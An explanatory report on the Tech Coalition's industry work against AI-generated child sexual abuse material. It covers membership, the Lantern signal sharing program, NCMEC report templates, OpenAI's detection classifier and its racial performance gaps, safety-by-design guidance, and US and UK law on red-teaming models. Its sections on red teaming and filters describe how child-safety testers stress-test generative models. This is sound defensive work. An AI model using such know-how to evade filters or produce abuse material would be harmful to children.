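# The Tech Coalition's work on AI-generated child sexual abuse material

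## The Tech Coalition and the AI developers that have joined it

The Tech Coalition is an alliance of technology companies that work together against online child sexual exploitation and abuse. A group of companies founded it in 2006. According to its *Annual transparency report 2025*, it has 60 members, including social networks, game companies, payment firms and web hosts. Since 2023 it has tried to adapt its work to generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request), and several companies that build such models are now members.

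The coalition was small for more than its first decade. The Tech Coalition says safety staff from different companies ran it as volunteers and met off the record at the end of their working day. In 2020 the members reorganised it, hired professional staff and set up a research fund. According to its US tax filings, member contributions were about $257,000 in 2019, $4.76 million in 2020 and, after some years of lower contributions, $4.2 million in 2024. All its funding comes from member companies, and it accepts none from government agencies.

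Member companies also govern the Tech Coalition. According to the annual report, Microsoft chairs the ten-seat board, and the other seats belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Roblox, Snap, TikTok, Verizon and the social app Yubo. In July 2026 the Tech Coalition (2026) announced that the board had chosen Erin Saltman, who comes from a similar industry body that deals with terrorism, to become chief executive on 1 September.

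Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other content that depicts the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM created or altered with generative AI, including altered pictures of real children. The Tech Coalition describes its field more widely as online child sexual exploitation and abuse (OCSEA), which also covers grooming, where an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, and sextortion, where someone threatens to share sexual images to extract money or more images. A model developer is a company that trains generative models, as distinct from a platform, which hosts what users post, although Google and Meta are both.

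### Why generative AI strains the existing system

The industry's main defence against CSAM detects copies of known images. Once an analyst confirms that an image shows abuse, software computes a hash of it, a digital fingerprint, which goes onto a shared list. Platforms hash each new upload, compare the result with the list and remove the file if it matches. US companies then report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline reporting system. Of the 57 members that answered the coalition's survey for 2025, 37 used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing tool for images.

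Hash lists do not include a newly generated image because no analyst has seen it, and adding its hash afterwards does little to help detect the next one. Companies therefore rely more on classifiers, which are models that estimate whether new content belongs to a category such as CSAM. The Tech Coalition counted 13 members with image classifiers in 2022 and 41 in 2025. The number with video classifiers rose from 4 to 32 over the same period. Some of that rise reflects a larger membership. Classifiers also make more mistakes than hash matching and leave more for people to review, because their results are estimates.

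Investigators have to work out whether there is a child to rescue. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, used to identify AI images by their overly polished look, but this was no longer a reliable guide in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Synthetic material can also harm real people. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) records that the AI videos the foundation found in 2025 often included real and recognisable victims.

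Potapov, the coalition's vice president of membership development, argues in the June 2026 article *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that generative AI companies are part of the production process because their platforms create content, whereas earlier platforms distributed it. A photo-sharing site can concentrate on what its users upload and send to one another. A model developer also has to worry about what was in the training data, what users ask for and what the model produces. Hash lists help with training data and uploads but do very little about new output.

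The IWF (2026) confirmed more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the count rose 40%, from 4,512 to 6,310, and that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The new figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting. They are not comparable with the 8,029 AI-generated items for 2025 in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which include video. The number of AI videos the IWF found has grown even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

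All of these figures count material that analysts found and confirmed. They depend partly on where the analysts looked and are a poor guide to how much material exists. Children themselves can ask a service to remove sexual images of them. According to InternetUA, the service had already received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed to be faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

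### Which AI developers have joined

Google describes itself as a founding member, so one large model developer belonged to the coalition long before generative AI was a product. Companies whose main business is AI have joined more recently.

OpenAI joined early, by December 2023 at the latest. That month the coalition held a briefing on generative AI for US child-safety experts, advocates and law enforcement, and the Tech Coalition named OpenAI among the 26 member companies that attended. OpenAI had no seat on the board that the Tech Coalition announced for 2023, but the annual report now lists Chelsea Carlson, who leads child safety investigations at the company, as a board member. OpenAI also hosted the coalition's hackathon in early 2026, where 56 people from 16 member companies spent two days working on safety tools, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026).

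The evidence likewise shows only that Anthropic had joined by 2025, when it mentioned its membership in a report marking one year since it signed the Safety by Design principles (Anthropic, 2025). These are commitments on generative AI that the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human published with AI companies in April 2024. At the time of the report, Anthropic's Claude models produced text but not images or video, so its position was rather different from that of a company making image models.

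Anthropic also appears in the coalition's directory of members' transparency reports. Its entry links to a general page on the company's voluntary commitments, while Amazon's links to a report specifically about CSAM, so the listed companies do not necessarily provide comparable information. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* refers smaller firms to Pathways, the coalition's free program of guidance for non-members.

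NVIDIA, which makes the chips that many AI models run on and also trains its own models, joined in 2025. The annual report doesn't give the month. Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, joined the same year. The other eleven new members were Block, Linktree, Medal, Padlet, Reddit, SoundCloud, Substack, Vimeo, VRChat, WeTransfer and Wizz. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) gave earlier figures of twelve new members and 59 in total. This section uses the annual report's figures of thirteen and 60 because that report came out four months later.

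The membership has grown a little since then. Automattic (2026), the company behind WordPress.com, announced in June that it had joined and said the coalition had more than 60 members.

### Stability AI's route from Pathways to membership

Six of the thirteen companies that joined in 2025, including Stability AI, had first taken part in Pathways. Stability AI says it entered the program that year to strengthen its child-safety practices, using the coalition's guidance and advice from peers. It then became a full member. The announcement followed Safer Internet Day, and *Stability AI Joins Tech Coalition to Combat Child Exploitation* (Kim, 2026) dates it to 11 February 2026, although the coalition counts the company as having joined in 2025.

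To become a member, a company has to meet nine conditions, which the Tech Coalition's *Membership criteria* set out and which also apply to existing members:

- It must be a technology-related company with at least one product that child sexual exploitation could reasonably affect. Firms that mainly sell moderation tools or services, and host no content themselves, cannot join.
- It must prohibit child sexual exploitation and abuse material in its public terms or policies.
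- It must be able to receive reports of illegal OCSEA and act on them as appropriate.
- It must want to combat OCSEA and help the rest of the industry do so.
- It must commit to helping advance technical approaches to the problem.
- It must support transparency and accountability.
- It must respect human rights and children's rights, and know the relevant international frameworks.
- It must engage with civil society, including groups that represent survivors.
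- It must take an active part in the coalition's meetings, seminars and working groups.

An outsider could check the public prohibition in a few minutes and the reporting channel with some effort. Most of the rest are statements of intent. None of the nine requires a company to match hashes, run a classifier or screen its training data, and none sets a standard for how a generative model must perform in testing. Membership is therefore decent evidence that Stability AI has a policy and a way to receive reports, but much weaker evidence about what its models will produce.

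Patricia Wood, Stability AI's head of integrity operations and harm prevention, says in the coalition's annual report that Pathways affirmed the company's existing safety-by-design work. Safety by design means assessing and reducing risks while a product is being built, before anyone reports harm. Wood also says the program gave the company an outside perspective and helped it prepare to publish its first transparency report. Stability AI does not name a safeguard that it added or changed because of the program.

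Wizz, a social app for teenagers and young adults, is a more concrete example. During a pilot of Elevate, a more hands-on version of Pathways, it adopted better detection tools, started reporting to NCMEC and updated its safety standards. The Tech Coalition says these changes brought Wizz up to its membership criteria. The process of joining can evidently change what a company does if it starts without basic safety measures. It is harder to tell from Stability AI's case whether the process changes much at a model developer that already has a safety team.

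### What members get, and who checks the results

Annual membership starts at US$10,000, according to the Tech Coalition's *Join the global tech community protecting children online*. Much of the benefit is access to other companies' specialists. In 2025 the coalition ran 30 knowledge-sharing groups, in which 340 experts from 53 companies spent 985 hours. If those are person-hours, each expert spent an average of only about three hours in the groups that year. Members also turn their discussions into guidance and templates that others can use.

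Members can also use a private library with a starter kit and sample policies, legal briefings from a global law firm, and mentoring that ranges from a single conversation to several months of regular contact. The Tech Coalition's *Membership services* also lists an independent assessment of a company's approach to child safety, with suggested improvements. The assessment is advisory, and Potapov tells prospective members that the coalition is "not here to audit your platform or tell you what to build".

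There is a good case for keeping these exchanges private. Potapov argues that conversations between peers are valuable because they happen without the pressure of public scrutiny. Potapov's job is to recruit members, but the argument is sound regardless. A safety team that has found a way around its own filters can help other developers by describing it, but doing so in public would also help offenders and might give useful material to a litigant or a competitor. Companies that expected publicity would probably share less. One member, the social app company Cantina, says in the annual report that when it met new kinds of harm, it could turn to the coalition and act jointly with others against the people responsible.

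The Tech Coalition itself measures the industry's progress, mainly by counting the "mileposts" its members complete. These are voluntary steps to prevent, detect and respond to abuse. Members completed 317 in 2025, up from 122 in 2024, which the coalition presents as more than double the rate of progress. But members report their own progress in a survey, which three of the 60 did not complete, and a board of member companies reviews the results. The published totals are not broken down by company, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA or Stability AI completed any of the 317. The totals also do not show whether a given step reduced abuse, and the coalition concedes that the impact of prevention is inherently difficult to measure.

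A company's influence within the coalition also depends partly on its membership tier. Members in the top tier, which provide the most support, help shape the coalition's priorities. In the Tech Coalition's description of the tiers from around 2024, regular members were eligible for the board, while small or new companies in the cheapest tier could only take part in committees. On those terms, a start-up that builds image models would have had little say in what counts as progress, even though it may be the kind of company the coalition most needs to reach.

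These points don't show that the milepost figures are wrong, and the coalition has been willing to pay for criticism. It commissioned the consultancy BSR to review Lantern, its program for sharing warning signals between companies, and BSR cautioned that relying too heavily on the program might weaken companies' individual efforts. Coalition membership could have the same effect if a company or its customers treated joining as a substitute for the company's own child safety work.

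The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a regulatory requirement that AI products be safe by design, which would apply whether or not a developer had joined a voluntary group. When the IWF's half-year figures came out on 5 October 2026, campaigners warned that regulation was struggling to keep pace with the technology (Milmo, 2026, *Rapid rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog*). A safe-by-design requirement could operate alongside private working groups. Each company's milepost results could also be published, since a developer can disclose that it has completed a step without disclosing the weakness that made the step necessary.

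## Briefings, report templates and signal sharing

The coalition began working on generative AI in 2023, when its members started meeting regularly to compare the problems they were seeing. It also held a webinar with Thorn on the risks to children, and brought companies together for a discussion at the Crimes Against Children Conference, an American event for investigators and child-protection workers. In December 2023 it briefed people outside the coalition in Washington, and it later held briefings in London, Brussels and Singapore.

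### Who came to the briefings

The Tech Coalition named 16 of the 26 member companies at the Washington briefing, but none of the outside guests.

The Tech Coalition was more open about its London event in May 2024, which 14 members attended. It listed the guests as the Home Office (the British interior ministry), the IWF, NCMEC, the WeProtect Global Alliance and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Safe Online, the coalition's partner in its research fund, also attended.

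The Brussels briefing, at Microsoft's office in November 2024, had the most official guest list. People came from the European Commission, the European Parliament, the Council of Europe, Europol, Interpol and the Irish media regulator. Civil society groups included Missing Children Europe, the hotline network INHOPE and the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for digital rights. The Tech Coalition named all 12 member companies that attended, and OpenAI was the only one whose main business was AI.

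The 2025 meeting in Singapore was bigger and had a wider agenda. More than 85 people from 16 countries attended, including representatives of 25 technology companies, according to the Tech Coalition's *Insights to Action*. Participants included the Singapore police, UNICEF, the ASEAN Secretariat, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and officials from several Asian governments.

Generative AI was only one of the subjects there, and most of the results concerned other kinds of abuse. Those results included a trial of software that estimates the risk of abuse in a livestream, a Korean-language classifier for grooming, and webinars to help police request records from companies. The coalition also promised a webinar on regional trends that would cover generative AI.

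### What became of the Washington undertakings

The Washington briefing ended with four commitments. One concerned red teaming, structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failures. Another concerned the Industry Classification System, a set of categories that many companies use to label abuse images and videos, often when reporting them to NCMEC.

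| Subject | Washington, December 2023 | Brussels, November 2024 | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Help companies explore ways to test for and reduce risks, with input from the US Department of Justice | Develop a resource for members on what to consider | Public guidance in 2026 |
| Lantern | Advance its use for sharing information that supports safety evaluations and safeguards | Explore how companies may use it to share AI-related signals | 327 AI-related signals in 2024 and 5,641 in 2025 |
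| Industry Classification System | Review and update it to cover types of AI-generated abuse | Review it and consider whether it needs updates | Neither of the coalition's transparency reports for 2025 mentions an AI revision |
| Reports to NCMEC | Help develop an efficient process for referring AI-related reports | Develop a template, with advice from NCMEC and police agencies | Two templates, with a third planned |

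The promise to "review and update" the classification became a review of whether any update was necessary. That may have been reasonable, since the existing categories might work as well for synthetic images as for photographs. But the coalition doesn't appear to have said what the review concluded. Lantern's tags for CSAM are due to follow the classification from 2026, so any gap in how it handles AI-generated material would carry over to Lantern.

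The change to the Lantern commitment matters more. In Washington, the coalition spoke of sharing information that would help developers evaluate and safeguard their models. Later, in Brussels, it spoke of exploring whether companies could share signals about AI-generated abuse, which is closer to what Lantern already did. A list of harmful web addresses is useful to a social network, but it does little to help a model developer test whether its safeguards work.

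The clearest result is a template for reporting to NCMEC, which the coalition had developed with NCMEC's input by the London briefing, five months after the one in Washington. It then sought comments from Britain's National Crime Agency, and after the Brussels briefing it planned to consult Interpol and Europol too. This was a sensible use of the briefings because NCMEC passes many reports to police outside the United States.

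### Why AI finds need their own report templates

In a typical CyberTipline report, a company provides a file that a user uploaded or sent, along with what it knows about the account. An AI-related report may instead concern an image that a user tried to generate, an accidental result of a safety test, or an old photograph in a training dataset. Each calls for a different response, but an analyst who sees only an image and an "AI" label may not be able to tell which it is.

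A working group that included people from leading AI companies wrote the main template, which is for reports of AI-generated CSAM. According to the Tech Coalition, the template covers details such as the user's prompts, the model's outputs and any sharing of the content across platforms. The prompts can help an investigator understand what the user wanted. The outputs show whether the model refused or produced content, and evidence of sharing may point to another company with relevant records.

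NCMEC has been updating the CyberTipline's format so that companies can enter this kind of information in structured fields. The coalition says its template is helping to shape key parts of that update. The fields are optional, so their value will depend on how many companies fill them in.

Red-team tests of image models sometimes generate CSAM, so model developers wrote a separate template for reporting it. If a developer reported this material through the ordinary process, NCMEC or the police might spend time looking for a suspect who was actually an authorised tester. The template states that the material came from a controlled test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so analysts can separate it from urgent cases.

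The coalition planned a third template in 2026 for CSAM that developers find in training data. Such an image may well show a real child, but the developer may know nothing about who made or posted it. The most useful information would probably be where the file came from, when the developer collected it and whether its hash was already on a list.

These distinctions also affect how to read the national statistics. The totals usually quoted for AI-related CyberTipline reports are about 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Even if accurate, these totals don't show how many reports came from companies scanning training data, or how many gave police anything to act on. One developer scanning a very large dataset could file a huge number of reports even if offenders' behavior hadn't changed.

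ROOST, which develops free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that better tools can also raise the number of reports, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. It adds that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing.

### How a signal moves through Lantern

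The coalition launched Lantern in 2023 to help companies warn each other, whereas CyberTipline reports serve investigators. Participants share signals, which are pieces of information that might help other companies find related abuse, such as web addresses, hashes, keywords or account details. At the end of 2025, the program had 31 participants, including 28 technology companies and three financial institutions.

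Applicants must show that they have staff who can investigate signals by hand and a privacy policy that tells users how the company shares their information. They also sign a legal agreement with the other participants.

Signal sharing starts when a company finds a breach of its own rules on child sexual exploitation. The company takes action on its own service, and someone reviews the information before the company shares it. The law must permit the sharing, and the signal must be necessary and proportionate to the problem. The company then adds at least one tag describing the abuse and uploads the signal to ThreatExchange, a secure system that Meta built and provides free.

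Other participants can look the signal up or match it against their own data. Lantern has no automatic enforcement, and each company must investigate a match and may act only if it finds a breach of its own policies, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Companies can then record what they found, so the others can see whether the signal was useful.

In one case, Meta was investigating a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be arranging paid meetings with children. It reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM. It closed the accounts and reported them. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

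Human review protects people from losing accounts at several companies because of one company's mistake. It also takes time, and participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025. Only five companies used a direct software connection to ThreatExchange that year, while 22 relied on its user interface and four hadn't finished setting up access. The coalition wants more companies to connect directly and is working on better ways to handle hashes and web addresses in bulk.

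### The AI-related signals

In 2025, companies shared 5,641 signals concerning AI-related CSAM or content, up from 327 in 2024. These made up about 0.6% of all signals shared in 2025. In its press release *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026), the Tech Coalition rounded the number to 5,000 and described the change as a 17-fold increase.

AI is a larger part of the program than the 0.6% suggests, because web addresses and hashes, which companies can share in bulk, made up 96% of all signals. Of the few specific harms the coalition counted separately, AI-related content had the highest count, ahead of CSAM distribution (3,847), grooming (2,375) and sextortion (1,215). These counts depend on what companies choose to share, so they don't measure how common each harm is.

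All 5,641 signals were web addresses shared by social media companies. The most common were links to "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Some of these services were apps in major app stores and others were websites. A social network that receives such a link can look for posts and advertisements that promote the service. The link alone doesn't identify a victim or an offender, or show whether anyone has tried to misuse a general-purpose AI model.

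Lantern accepts prompts as signals, but the coalition counts them together with keywords, so the number of prompts is unknown. Companies shared 32,729 prompts and keywords combined in 2025. None appears in the AI-related total, so companies either filed the prompts under other harms or gave them no specific harm tag. The number of nudify links that led to action is also unknown. Across all types of signal, participants reported action in 2025 against at least 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

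The coalition asked BSR, which had assessed Lantern before its launch, to review the human rights risks of sharing AI-related signals. BSR said AI could increase the volume of abuse that companies see and require them to give police more detailed information. It also said the offenders would be more likely to be minors themselves. Its advice, which also covered Lantern's expansion to financial institutions, was mostly to apply the existing rules consistently, keep the tags and guidance up to date and continue to vet applicants carefully.

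A teenager who uses a nudify service to make a fake nude of a classmate can do real harm, but sending that teenager's details to 30 companies could also do lasting harm. In 2025 the coalition introduced a rule for cases where a minor is the main perpetrator. Companies must take extra care to check that sharing is necessary, mark the signal as sensitive and, with the coalition's help, send it only to the company directly concerned.

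The coalition promised a workstream for 2026 in which participants that offer AI services would work out how best to share and use signals. It isn't clear whether that work has begun. The coalition also said it would try to bring AI companies' own signals into the program, and OpenAI began taking part in November 2026.

### OpenAI's entry and its free classifier

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a package of child-safety measures on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company had begun exchanging signals through Lantern. OpenAI already had a seat on the coalition's board, but joining Lantern is a more practical commitment. OpenAI can see what people ask a model to do and which images they upload to it, which a social network usually can't. It is too early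 to know how much of this information OpenAI will share.

OpenAI also released an image classifier, free to organisations it approves. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM and separately indicates whether it may be AI-generated. OpenAI says it is the first broadly available classifier to do so. The separate indication could help reviewers decide what to look at first, though they would still have to consider whether a synthetic image shows a real child.

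In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse, as OpenAI also reported. Reviewers would have less work and see fewer harmless private pictures.

Three early users reported results that should not be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

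Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it falls short. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card covers both photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI acknowledges weaker results for the youngest children and some demographic groups, and has not tested the classifier on video.

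The largest published gap is by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of the other groups. If the test images are representative, a company that relied on this classifier would protect Black children less well.

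Rodriguez and colleagues still give OpenAI credit for publishing the figures, because other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards and may have equally large gaps. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST, which helped OpenAI with the launch, so the group is not entirely disinterested. But they are right that nobody can correct a disparity they don't know about. They also expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

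The model card includes a warning that success in a test may not carry over to an ordinary website. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In a test set of 5,000 abusive and 5,000 harmless images, it would flag 4,500 correctly and five wrongly. Among a million uploads that include 100 abusive images, it would find 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A small company that planned its review team around the test result would soon have more flagged images than the team could check.

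Companies therefore need more than access to a classifier. OpenAI requires applicants to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop, a free tool from ROOST, provides both and connects to the new classifier. OpenAI has also engaged the Tech Coalition, which already sublicenses PhotoDNA to other companies, to help widen access. Wider access could be particularly useful to start-ups that generate images and have no safety team, provided they can find people to review what is flagged.

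ROOST is separately studying the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI calls in its model card for independent tests that the whole industry could share. Until those tests exist, a company choosing between classifiers will have very little to compare OpenAI's published results with.

### Research on generative AI

OpenAI also introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. The company removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help. Its advisers included Caoilte Ó Ciardha of the University of Kent, which has received money from the coalition's research fund.

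The Tech Coalition Safe Online Research Fund has put more than $2.75 million into 16 projects on many aspects of online abuse. For its fourth year it concentrated on generative AI and chose three:

- The University of Kent is studying how the spread of AI-generated CSAM may change the attitudes and behaviour of people who engage with CSAM, and how offenders and prevention services may respond.
- Western Sydney University's Young and Resilient Research Centre is asking young people what they want from AI safety policy, in a project called "Youth Voices on AI".
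- SaferNet Brasil, a Brazilian online-safety organisation, is using interviews and workshops to learn about adolescents' experiences of generative AI and its misuse by other young people.

The Brazilian project is directly relevant to BSR's concern about offenders who are minors. Kent's project could help settle whether synthetic material leads people to offend further, which matters for both policing and treatment. The coalition's 2025 annual report includes no findings from any of the three projects.

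Its example of research in use comes from a different Kent project, about people who search for CSAM. Google used that work to revise the warnings and help links it shows after such searches. The coalition says the changes led to measurable reductions in harmful searching but doesn't give the measurements.

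## Guidance on designing, testing and reporting on generative models

The coalition also publishes voluntary advice on how to build and test generative models and what to disclose about them. The advice includes a five-step model of safety by design, which the Tech Coalition says reflects how some of its members work. The five-step model therefore summarises existing practice and doesn't set a standard that a company could pass or fail.

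### The safety-by-design model

Developers first try to understand the risks through research, testing, their own specialists and outside groups. The risks depend on the product. An image generator might alter a photograph of a real child, while a text model might help someone write grooming messages. Potapov warns that companies often assume they have no child-safety problem because all their users are adults, although adults can use a tool to harm children who don't use it themselves. Potapov also wants companies to assess each new capability, such as voice cloning or a memory of past conversations, before releasing it.

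The next step is for the developer to build protections into the model by setting policies, deciding who is responsible for them, removing harmful material from the training data and testing the model rigorously. Cleaning the data may not be enough. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes preliminary results from an international team that includes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University. Even after the team filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children, the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. Models can combine things they learned separately, so a developer that has removed all the CSAM it can find still has to test the finished model.

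Developers then add input filters, which check a request before the model responds, and output filters, which check the response before the user sees it. A company needs both, because a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful result. But these filters usually run on the company's own service and do much less for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Similarly, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that testing a base model before release can't fully prevent later misuse.

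The fourth step, iteration, is the vaguest. It consists of committing to keep improving and partnering with outside experts. Potapov is more specific and asks whether companies track the problems they find in testing, fix them and test again before they decide to release a model.

Finally, developers share what they have learned through working groups, Lantern, briefings, transparency reports and joint commitments with other companies.

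The coalition also offers a quick risk check for any company that builds or deploys generative AI:

1. Do we have published child safety standards?
2. Have we assessed child safety risks in training data?
3. Do we run red teaming for child safety misuse?
4. Do we have clear escalation pathways for harmful outputs?
5. Do we publish transparency or safety reports?

A company could answer yes to all five questions and still have poor safeguards. A single afternoon of testing would count as red teaming, and the check doesn't cover what the tests found or whether the company filters prompts or outputs, although filtering is a step in the coalition's model. The check is probably most useful to a start-up that hasn't thought much about the subject, because any "no" gives it somewhere to begin.

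### What Pathways adds

Companies that want more detail can apply to join Pathways, whose library includes guidance written for generative AI model companies. The guidance itself isn't public, but Potapov lists what a company with a launched model should have at a minimum, and says Pathways covers each item in detail:

- published child safety standards
- documented procedures for finding and removing CSAM from datasets before training or fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model)
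- a process for assessing how people might misuse new features before launch
- red teaming that covers child safety
- tools that block known CSAM and identify likely new CSAM in both inputs and outputs
- classifiers that detect grooming, coercion and manipulation, which keyword filters often miss
- a written procedure for extreme material that turns up during testing
- enough governance to produce a transparency or safety report on request

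This list is a better guide than the risk check, mainly because it includes the filters and specifies what they need to catch. But it gives no figures, so a developer can't learn from it how accurate a classifier should be or how much testing is enough before a release.

According to the Tech Coalition's *Pathways*, participants from outside the coalition must work for a technology company that hosts user-generated content or communications, or provides access to them. Vendors that don't manage user content can't apply. Read strictly, this would exclude a small developer that only releases models for other people to run. The coalition probably doesn't intend that, since it wrote guidance for model companies, but the rule could be clearer.

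Members get separate resources on AI-generated CSAM, covering strategies, policies and tools, and can attend private webinars with outside experts. Outsiders can't compare the members' material with the Pathways guidance, so they can't easily tell how much a start-up misses by not paying to join.

### Testing without producing illegal material

The coalition's public guidance on red teaming is a short paper, the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), which came out in July. It names six qualities of good testing:

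- Risk-based: testers start from how offenders exploit children and work out how the system could contribute.
- Realistic: tests reflect how people actually misuse products, including in different languages and over several steps.
- Expert-informed: child-safety specialists and lawyers help choose the tests and judge the results.
- Rigorous: the team documents its methods, judges every output by the same criteria and runs enough tests to tell a systematic weakness from an isolated one.
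- Iterative: the tests change as models, safeguards and patterns of misuse change.
- Transparent: the team records what it tested, how and why, and explains the limitations when it publishes results.

The paper also distinguishes manual testing from automated testing. In manual testing, an expert can follow up an odd response and find an unforeseen weakness. But the expert makes relatively few attempts and chooses ones that seem likely to succeed, so the model's failure rate in these tests is a poor guide to its failure rate in ordinary use. Automated testing runs large numbers of prompts, which gives broader coverage and better statistics, but it may miss entirely new problems. The two methods work well together because a developer can add a weakness found by an expert to the automated tests and check for it after every update.

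Unlike most other safety testers, child-safety testers generally can't try to produce the harmful content itself, because making or possessing CSAM is a crime even when the purpose is to prevent abuse, so they use lawful substitutes. Potapov suggests testing for behaviour such as grooming, coercion and manipulation, and checking whether upload scanning and output moderation work. Potapov also advises companies to involve lawyers before testing starts and to agree on what staff will do if illegal material appears by accident. US companies must report such material to NCMEC, and the coalition has written a separate template for these reports.

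Developers can use substitutes to check whether their filters catch what they should. Substitutes are less useful for estimating how often an image model would produce illegal material if a request got past the filters, which is probably what developers most need to know. The coalition accepts that the legal limits reduce what developers can learn from testing.

### The law in the United States and Britain

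As of September 2025, US federal law did not protect companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM, according to Mithani. Arkansas and some other states had made exceptions for such testing in their own laws, but these exceptions don't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a report on the subject, told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders ignore such restrictions.

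Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners that can legally store and review CSAM, which slows their work. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, said the organization would do more red teaming itself if the legal risks were clearer.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a law that would protect responsible testers from prosecution. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did for good-faith cybersecurity researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Private agreements with individual companies would not protect anyone else.

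The main objection is that an offender might pose as a safety researcher. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a company employs or has under contract. This would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers, who may be the most willing to publish unfavorable results.

The American position doesn't seem to have changed much since. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn repeated the call for a safe harbor after the "Grok debacle" involving Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states to allow a safe harbor for good-faith work to prevent CSAM. Protection under state law would help but would have the same gap as the Arkansas exception. In its July 2026 paper, the coalition still treats the legal limits as a given and asks policymakers to create conditions for clearly defined testing.

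Britain has gone further. In November 2025, Hanson (2025) explained for the government in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed. The government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers.

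The power is now in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The Secretary of State must make regulations that create a defence for authorised testers before authorising particular people or organisations. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and create offences for testers who break the rules. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister's promise that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that testing would have "strict mandatory operational safeguards".

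It isn't clear whether ministers have authorised any testers yet. Without authorisation, a British developer that deliberately produced CSAM in a test would have no defence under section 111.

The defence could eventually cover more than images. The Act's list of offences includes possessing written guidance on abusing children, so an authorised organisation could also test what a text model will explain. The list also includes a new offence of making, possessing or supplying tools adapted to create abuse images, so a tester with permission could possess such a tool to study it. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says this offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers.

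AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. It is helping to design rules to stop material from leaking and protect the researchers who have to see it. Those are good reasons to keep the group small, but a small group can't test every model on the market. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The Act does not currently require developers to test whether their models can produce abuse material.

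### What a count of failures can show

The coalition argues in its paper that people often misread red-teaming results. If a company reports 500 harmful outputs, the failure rate is 50% if its testers made 1,000 attempts, but 0.005% if they made 10 million. A company may also report more failures than it did the year before because it tested more thoroughly or got better at recognising harmful outputs.

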